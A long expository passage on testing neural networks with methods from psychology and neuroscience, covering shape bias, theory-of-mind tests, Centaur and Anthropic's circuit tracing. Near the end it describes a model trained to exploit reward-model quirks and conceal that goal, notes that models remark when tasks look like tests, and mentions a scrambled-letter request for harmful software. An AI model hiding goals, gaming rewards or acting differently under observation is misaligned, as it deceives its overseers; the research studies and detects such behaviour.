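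Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When a range of convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, only 4 per cent of answers matched the shape and 21 per cent the texture. About three quarters matched neither, so the well-known percentages describe a minority of such networks' answers to these images.

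Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from pictures at a time instead of putting two kinds in conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them. Large squares destroyed the overall shape, and small ones destroyed local shape as well. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without overall shape, but only 28 per cent when local shape was also removed. In that last condition, people kept 76 per cent, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern method kept 62 per cent.

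These results contradict those of Geirhos and colleagues less directly than the two titles suggest. Cue-conflict experiments measure which information a network follows when cues disagree, and removal experiments measure which information it needs. A driver may likewise follow the satnav whenever it disagrees with the road signs, yet manage well when it is off. The popular conclusion that these networks recognise objects by texture alone is still wrong.

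### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Some newer classifiers still favour texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers, mostly followed texture when an image's shape and texture indicated different objects. Encoders trained with guidance from language shifted clearly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a similar shift in networks whose training images were made more like what a developing child sees.

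Many current systems are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, note that these models rely on shape more than their vision encoders do. They tested such models on seven other conflicts between cues and collected answers from more than 54,000 people. In one conflict, a written word names a different object from the one in the picture. Another combines the coarse, blurry part of one picture with the fine detail of a second.

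| Share of answers | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture, not right | 51% | 72% | 47% | 53% |
| Coarse part, not fine detail | 80% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Pictured object, not written word | 68% | 93% | 57% | 88% |

The models differed from people and from one another, often in opposite directions. But all of them shared a few preferences with people, such as choosing the picture in front over the one behind. So there is no general answer to whether networks see like people, even for models released within about a year of each other.

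Instructions changed some of these preferences far more than others. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked for the written word, Gemma-4-12B gave it 99 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent. When they asked for the coarse part of the picture, it gave that 57 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent. If an instruction can reverse a preference, that preference is better evidence of how the model interpreted the question than of what it can see.

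### Do language models keep track of what people believe?

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. The usual test involves a false belief, so that anyone who answers from the facts alone will be wrong. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. The right answer is that she thinks the bag contains chocolate.

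Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to several language models. The May 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of them. The January 2022 version solved 70 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children do.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, slightly altered the stories in two of the tasks that GPT-3.5 had passed. In each altered version of the popcorn story, Sam has no reason to expect chocolate.

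| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the other task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. When Ullman asked GPT-3.5 where Mark thinks the cat is, it gave a 99 per cent probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

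Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. A program that answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised its answers, and is not 99 per cent of the way to multiplication. The comparison is fair only if the altered stories test the same ability as the originals, and Ullman accepts that some failures may come from a poor grasp of scenes or of words like "in" and "on". A model that fails to infer that Sam can see through transparent plastic will be wrong about what Sam believes, however well it reasons about beliefs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) records that the eight alterations came from only two of the 40 tasks.

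Kosinski responded with a much harder test in the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each false-belief story has three controls in which the person's belief is true, because Sam looks into the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. Every story also appears with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and each version has one question about the facts and one about the belief. To solve a task, a model must answer all 16 questions correctly.

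GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the revised tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent. The older GPT-3 had solved 70 per cent of the original tasks, so most of its apparent success had depended on the missing controls or on other flaws in the tasks. But the models answered correctly more often than the new scores suggest. A model that gets each answer right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets all 16 right in only 0.9¹⁶, or 19 per cent, of the tasks. At 98 per cent accuracy, it solves 72 per cent of them. Kosinski again compares the best score with that of six-year-olds, but the comparison is loose because the children's results come from earlier studies with other tasks.

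Later models have mostly done better, though unevenly. On the false-belief tasks in *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 89, while the smaller Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3 32B scored about 50. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave established tests and altered versions of them to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It concludes that reasoning makes success less fragile.

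*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o has a consistent model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which demands more than correct answers. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often conflicted with its own judgments of what they thought. This is better evidence than another test score would be, because someone who predicts actions from beliefs should make predictions that match the beliefs they attribute. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

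A model may also pass a false-belief test by a method that isn't specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found parts that track whether a representation differs from the present state of the world. A photograph of the cat in the basket is out of date once the cat has moved, just as John's belief is, and these parts help in both cases. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has something specific to beliefs. Passing the test is therefore not enough to establish a special ability to reason about minds. This doesn't show that the model's success is fake, since people may use general abilities for such tasks too.

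### Familiar tests, small changes and repeated answers

Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of the classic psychological tests, so Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write new stories. A model can't solve these by repeating a stored answer, but it can still apply a stored pattern, such as "people look for the object where it used to be". Ullman's question about Mark tests for this, because the pattern gives the wrong answer. Kosinski has also put the tasks online, and models trained since then may have learned from them, so a high score on the same tasks is now weaker evidence than it was for GPT-4.

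A change in wording that would not matter to a person can change a model's answer. Ullman had to correct one result because an accidental extra space in the story had changed GPT-3.5's most likely answer from popcorn to chocolate. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, see such sensitivity as a reason to experiment more carefully. They distinguish searching for the wording that scores best from varying the wording systematically to test a claim. An experimenter can also return to exactly the same model with a slightly different question, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first one.

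Holtzman and Tan also say that being observed doesn't change how language models act. This is no longer a safe assumption, because the written reasoning of some recent models includes comments that a task looks like a test.

Repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from many participants. Kosinski collected 1,000 completions of some prompts, which gives a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points, but that margin covers only the randomness in one model's answers to one prompt. Suppose an experimenter tries 10 wordings 100 times each, and the model is always right with seven of them and always wrong with the other three, for an average of 70 per cent. The margin of error is about 3 points if the experimenter treats the 1,000 answers as independent, but about 35 points if the experimenter treats the 10 wordings as the sample. A claim about wordings in general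 should use the larger margin.

Infinite Faculty recommends mixed models, a statistical method from psychology that separates the variation due to wordings, test items and other sources. But data from a single network can't show how much results vary between networks, even with this method. In the tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, the share of answers that followed the pictured object ranged from 29 to 97 per cent within the Qwen3.5 family alone.

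### Controls from animal research

Researchers who study animals have long had to test subjects that can't follow instructions and may perceive a task differently from the person who designed it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, propose that AI researchers borrow methods from animal research to avoid crediting a system with abilities it lacks or missing abilities it has.

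Experiments on dogs show how a test can miss an ability. Researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen, so researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later experiments showed that the moving container had distracted them. When researchers used other methods, dogs seemed to keep track of the objects.

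Something similar happened with language models and arithmetic. A model receives text as tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while a less common number of the same length may be split into several, which makes it harder to line up the digits in a long sum. When researchers made the digits easier to line up, the models became much more accurate. Their earlier errors came partly from the way the numbers were presented, so they were poor evidence that the models couldn't add.

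Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, is a famous example of the opposite mistake. He seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof, but he was responding to slight movements that the questioner made without knowing it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by having people ask questions to which they didn't know the answers themselves, which Hans then failed to answer correctly.

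Kosinski's controls serve the same purpose for language models. Each false-belief story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so a model can't succeed by picking the more frequent word, and the swapped versions reveal any general preference for one of them. But experimenters can only rule out cues they have thought of, and nobody can list every regularity a network might have picked up from billions of pages. Controls for AI systems will therefore probably always be less complete than Pfungst's.

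Voudouris and colleagues also cite image classifiers as an example of Clever Hans, because changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make the classifiers fail. They say these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. The failures are real, but the experiments by Burgert and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation.

### When is a match with people evidence?

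Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers had only weak evidence that networks recognise objects the way people do. According to Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, they demand severe tests, meaning tests that would very probably have shown this claim to be false if it were. A network with millions of adjustable parameters can match human results for many reasons, so a match alone is not a severe test.

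A match between a network's behaviour and people's is strong evidence that they use the same procedure only if the test is severe, meaning that a different procedure would be unlikely to produce the match. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the network uses the same procedure as people or a different one. If the same procedure would produce a match 90 per cent of the time and a different one 80 per cent, a match raises the probability that the procedure is the same from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. If a different procedure would produce a match just 5 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

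Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that many studies rely on the rule that if a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do. Researchers who believed this rule would also have to deny that a network correlated with human data whenever it clearly did something humans don't do. Instead, they usually say that the network needs better training or some additional mechanism.

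The more plausible rule, according to Guest and Martin, is that a model that does what humans do should correlate with human data. But a model can correlate with human data without doing what humans do, just as streets can be wet when it hasn't rained. Different procedures can give the same result, as with Marr's cash register.

This is logically correct, and it rules out a common shortcut, but behaviour can still be evidence about mechanisms. Suppose two children both answer 4 × 6 and 9 × 6 correctly, one from memory and one by adding sixes. The second child will take longer on 9 × 6 than on 4 × 6 and will sometimes be out by exactly six, so an experimenter who records times and errors can tell the two apart. Guest and Martin themselves say that they don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. How strongly a match in behaviour supports a shared mechanism depends on how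 many rival mechanisms the experiment could have ruled out.

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest warn more broadly that psychologists tend to collect experimental effects without strong theories, while AI researchers tend to treat their products as theories of the mind. Each field could then reinforce the other's weakness. For example, a psychologist might run a familiar test on a chatbot, and an engineer might present the score as a discovery about thought. Van Rooij and Guest don't reject every combination of the two fields, and their criticism, like Rakover's, mainly concerns using networks to explain people. But the same caution applies to describing the networks themselves, since saying that a bank's loan system "understands risk" also claims more than its decisions show.

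### Centaur, a model of human choices

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human behaviour. To build it, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, with more than ten million choices by human participants. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this collection, called Psych-101. Centaur predicts people's choices well in many kinds of experiment, including tests of memory, learning and decision-making. Its developers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and report that its internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after the training.

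Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur predicts human choices well but deny that this makes it a theory of cognition. The model was trained to match human choices, so we should expect it to match them whatever mechanism it uses. They call the mistake of inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like performance the "ascription fallacy".

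They tested this on the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate planning from habit. A player chooses left or right. Left usually leads to room A and right to room B, but sometimes this is reversed. Suppose the player goes left, ends up in room B by chance and finds a prize there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will go left again, while one who plans will go right, because right usually leads to room B. People's choices show a mix of both strategies.

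Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task's structure but no special training on the task. These models matched human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training also reached a high similarity to human brain activity. So Centaur's similarity to human choices and brain activity is not good evidence that training on human choices gave it human-like mechanisms.

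The comparison is also limited because it covers one task, while the main claim for Centaur is that it works across many. The other models' results are evidence against a human-like mechanism in Centaur only if those models lack one themselves. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that they do lack one, but base this on how the models are built rather than on the two-step results. All the models learned from enormous amounts of human writing and might have acquired similar procedures, whether or not those procedures are human-like.

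A stricter test would change the task so that different mechanisms predict different choices. An experimenter could tell players halfway through that left now usually leads to room B and right to room A. A player who plans should switch sides at once, before winning any new prize, while one who relies on habit should take several rounds to switch. If Centaur switched as quickly as people do, and models that rely on habit or surface patterns in the text did not, that would be evidence about how Centaur chooses as well as what it chooses.

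## Experiments on the inside of networks

Anyone with a network's weights can look for its mechanism directly, by recording what its parts do and changing them, instead of inferring the mechanism from the network's answers. This is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a mechanism, following the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

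### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, lists reasons artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, with noise, and only while the probe stays in. With an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to millions of pictures, and the units will be unchanged a year later. A wiring map of a brain may not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly, but a network's weights show both.

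Researchers in different places can also study the same units. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in one layer of the image classifier Inception as a car detector. Because image classifiers reuse the same weights across the whole picture, there are fewer distinct units to study. The human primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of Inception have only about 1,000 distinct units, so researchers can examine every one.

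The greatest advantage is in experiments that alter the system. Ablation means switching off part of a system to see what changes; neuroscientists call it a lesion. Researchers removed trees or windows from the pictures a network generates by ablating some of its units. They also made a game-playing agent blind to one enemy without damaging its other skills. Another group rewrote a large part of an image network by hand and inserted it into the original network.

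This access removes most of the obstacles to collecting data about a network, but researchers still have to work out what the data mean. They can test whether full access is enough by trying their methods on a system that people already understand.

### Neuroscience on a video game chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its overall plan down to each of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped every connection accurately enough to run old video games in a simulation. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for real play, so they studied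 only how each game started up.

They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

| Effect of disabling a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

No transistor on the chip is there for a particular game. Each belongs to a small circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and the chip uses these circuits for everything. Suppose that starting *Donkey Kong* involves a sum that carries a 1 into the last column, and that the other two games never need this. Disabling the transistor that handles the carry will then stop only *Donkey Kong*. A neuroscientist who found this might call it the *Donkey Kong* transistor. The result is repeatable, but it doesn't show what the transistor does or predict what will happen with a fourth game.

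Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as a sum. The choice of tasks was therefore partly at fault. Donders chose tasks that he thought differed by only one stage, whereas starting *Donkey Kong* differs from starting *Space Invaders* in many ways.

Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method used statistics to find which areas influence others. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds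 the results of sums, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

An obvious objection is that a chip isn't a brain. In a chip, transistors form logic gates and gates form adders, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from processors to brains, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts.

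The reply is only partly convincing, because a method may rely on something that brains have and chips lack. For example, if neighbouring neurons do similar jobs, their average activity may be more meaningful than that of neighbouring transistors. So although the study shows that these methods can produce plausible but useless findings even with complete data and perfect control, it doesn't show how often they mislead neuroscientists.

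### Testing the same tools on artificial networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trained networks as a better test of those tools than a chip. The networks' units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and some of these networks predict activity in the visual cortex well. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing.

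When researchers have no known answer to check a tool against, they need another way to judge it. Lindsay suggests using the tool to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then running an experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced a plausible but wrong explanation. Neuroscientists can do this with animals too, but the experiment they need is often impossible.

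Lindsay reviews several tests of this kind. One concerns selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds strongly to one thing, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. In artificial networks, selectivity mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists would expect, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Neuroscientists have assumed for decades that a cell that responds strongly to something is important for processing it. Lindsay blames this assumption partly on old equipment, which could record only one neuron at a time.

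Another popular method checks whether two systems treat the same inputs as similar. If cats and dogs produce similar activity in both systems and cars produce different activity, the systems count as alike in that respect. A 2019 study of networks with loops found that such comparisons depended partly on features unrelated to how the networks performed the task. Analysing how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

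Neuroscientists often explain a puzzling result by appealing to something they couldn't record, such as a chemical signal or input from another region. Researchers who study artificial networks can't do this, because they can record everything in the network. Lindsay concludes that recording technology was never the only limit on progress in neuroscience. Researchers with full access to a network can test an explanation easily, but they still have to think of one worth testing.

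### How researchers trace a mechanism

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published one of the most detailed methods for experimenting on the inside of a network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they find candidate features inside a language model, trace how these affect one another, change some of them and check whether the model responds as predicted.

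Because of superposition, a single unit in a language model usually has several unrelated roles, so units are a poor basis for an explanation. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's layers of units. The transcoder has far more units than the layers it imitates, but training penalises it for using many at once. This makes each of its units, which the researchers call features, more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, they used a transcoder with 30 million features, of which only a hundred or so are active at each token.

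Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most. The label is a guess that further experiments can test. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Photographs of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages activated the feature. Only the bridge itself produced the strongest activity, so the feature did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature influences what the model writes.

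The next step is to calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones by multiplying its activity by the strength of its connection to them. Suppose three features feed into one that makes the model more likely to write "Austin" (the numbers are invented).

| Source | Activity | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
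| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total is 3.6, and "Texas" accounts for 56 per cent of it. To make the contributions add up exactly, the researchers hold some parts of the model fixed, including attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. They also add correction terms wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layers' output.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with a point for each feature and an arrow for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least important points, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

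The graph describes a model rebuilt out of transcoder features, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the pairs identically.

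### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training. The correct answer alone doesn't show which it did.

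In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that favour naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

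Lindsey and colleagues also tested what happened when they replaced the intermediate step. They first ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Some other swaps also worked, but they needed stronger activation when the new place was not a US state.

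The answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced it. Lindsey and colleagues could change the content of one stage without changing the question, whereas Donders could only assume that his stages existed.

The swap is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that step. The researchers pushed the "Texas" features below zero, which goes further than switching them off, and the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" may also help produce the answer in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two routes coexist, and they found several mechanisms working in parallel for almost every prompt.

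Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a common way to measure how much one part of a network contributes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives "Austin" a probability of 80 per cent for the Dallas sentence and 5 per cent for the Oakland one. A researcher copies only the activity of the "Texas" features from the Dallas run into the Oakland run, and the probability of "Austin" rises from 5 to 65 per cent. The copied features have recovered

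(65 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.8

of the difference. If the direct route from "Dallas" did most of the work, copying "Texas" would recover much less.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish between necessary and sufficient circuits. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if it can still produce the behaviour when the rest of the network's activity is replaced with activity from a different input. In the earlier six-photograph example, units A and B are sufficient but not necessary, because the other three units can replace them. Ablating A and B would have no visible effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that they do nothing. Large models often have such backups, and Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

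### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku satisfying |
| 50% | Prompts for which the transcoder version of a smaller, 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original |
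| 60–80% | Variation in a behaviour that a typical circuit explains, according to Barez and colleagues |

Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the examples they published because these had worked. The figures above therefore don't mean that researchers understand a quarter, or half, of a language model.

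Calling a graph "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. The neuroscientist Lindsay cites a warning from the philosopher Carl Craver that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding. A neuroscientist could have felt that pleasure on discovering the *Donkey Kong* transistor. The Dallas example deserves more confidence because the researchers predicted the result of a specific change and then made that change.

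Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model whose hidden goal they already knew. Its developers had trained it to exploit odd preferences of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to keep this secret. One such preference was for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suited the dish. A feature representing these preferences was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, but in only one case when they gave the model the same sentences without the dialogue format.

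The model tended to follow a poem with a rhyme about having written it. Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. The case of chocolate in recipes was more complicated, because ordinary recipe features had stronger direct connections to chocolate. The method did much better here than the lesions did on the chip, but the researchers knew what kind of goal they were looking for. Finding a goal that nobody suspects would be harder, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important reasoning of this sort.

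They say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. Ameisen and colleagues measured what they lost by simplifying a graph of how a model completes an acronym. They scored each version for completeness, the share of the important inputs that come from features still in the graph. The graph scored 0.87 with 236 points, 0.70 with 55 points (their usual setting), and 0.58 with 27 points. These scores measure the loss in what Sarkar calls lossy compression.

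### What tracing leaves out

The largest gap in the 2025 method was attention. The researchers hold attention fixed, so a graph shows what information the model took from an earlier word but not why it used that word. In one example, a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

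The correction terms are another gap, since nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled letters to ask the model for harmful software, and it refused. Nearly all the points on the scrambled words were correction terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to treat questions as unanswerable by default, until a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features. The graphs show only active features, so they omit this suppression. The researchers found it by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

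Some features are narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them. They found none, and the features in larger transcoders tended to be even narrower.

The transcoder version may also reach the same answer as the model by different steps. For the incomplete analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", a simpler transcoder showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other through several layers. Anthropic's preferred version merges such chains into a single step, which is easier to read but may not be what the model does. When the researchers made the same change in the model and its transcoder version, the effects were similar one layer later but then diverged increasingly.

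### Improvements since early 2025

Anthropic addressed the problem with attention a few months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains why a model draws on a particular token by finding pairs of features that increase attention when they match. In the Aunt Sally passage, one feature might stand for "the current word is Aunt" and the other for "the word before this one was Aunt".

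Much of the work in 2026 has extended tracing to other kinds of network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b, which takes pictures as well as text, although human experts still have to work out the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, and traces influences in both directions between text and picture. *ADAG* (2026) is meant to describe the graphs automatically, which would save much of the labour. Covering more kinds of network doesn't in itself raise the share of prompts that researchers can explain.

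In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues complain that the field still has no standard way to evaluate an explanation. Researchers often report only the examples on which a method works. They also too rarely compare the method with simpler ones, such as behavioural tests or measuring individual units. Barez and colleagues propose checking whether an explanation stays the same when a researcher rewords the prompt or retrains the transcoder from a different random start. They also propose testing whether people can use the explanation, for example to fix a fault.

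Keller and Eisenmann (2026) likewise conclude in *Understanding Large Language Models* that such methods are still far from explaining all the behaviours and abilities of language models. The worst-case results on finding circuits suggest that some searches will remain infeasible, but they don't identify which ones.

### Do internal findings replace psychological explanations?

Researchers would still need psychology even if they could trace every step inside a network. Jonas and Kording had a record of every step in the chip and still needed to know what an adder was for. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* cites their study in asking whether the processes behind behaviour are best inferred by examining the processor. He et al. make the same point about flocks of birds. One rule that birds follow is to steer in the average direction of their neighbours, which nobody could discover by studying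 a single bird.

What a network was trained to do can explain patterns that a graph of one answer would miss. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when the answer was 29. GPT-4 was trained to predict text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. The researchers had predicted from this training that language models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

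The same reasoning predicted a result on another task, decoding messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent if it was an unlikely string of words. A graph might show which features led to a wrong count of 29 letters, but it wouldn't give a reason to expect trouble with ciphers. The explanation from training, however, doesn't show how GPT-4 counts. Ku and colleagues use Marr's three levels to argue that researchers need both kinds of account, along with psychological experiments on the procedures in between.

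Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals. A search for a mechanism begins with a behaviour to explain, and an ablation is informative only if researchers measure its effect on that behaviour. They also doubt that a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists can divide an animal into organs, cells or molecules, and none of these divisions is the only correct one.

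On this view, it isn't necessarily a fault that transcoders of different sizes find broader or narrower features, because each set may suit a different purpose. That seems right, but some divisions are still better than others. A feature that is active in only some of the cases where a model writes "during" is of limited use to someone who wants to know when the model will write that word.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that explaining how a language model handles grammar requires using the concepts of linguistics or reinventing them. A researcher can't look for the part of a model that tracks the subject of a sentence without the concept of a subject. They are replying to pessimists such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has argued that if simple rules for recognising a pedestrian existed, the problem would have been solved long ago.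 Linguists have found compact concepts that capture much of how people use language, and these have also proved useful for studying language models.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that features and graphs are simplified stand-ins for the model, and that the concepts in them may come from the researchers rather than the model. People do choose labels such as "Texas", and one of the features behind that label responds mainly to law and government in Texas. But if the label had nothing to do with how the model works, swapping "Texas" for "California" would probably not have produced California's capital. The swap supports the label for this sentence, though the same features may do something else in another.

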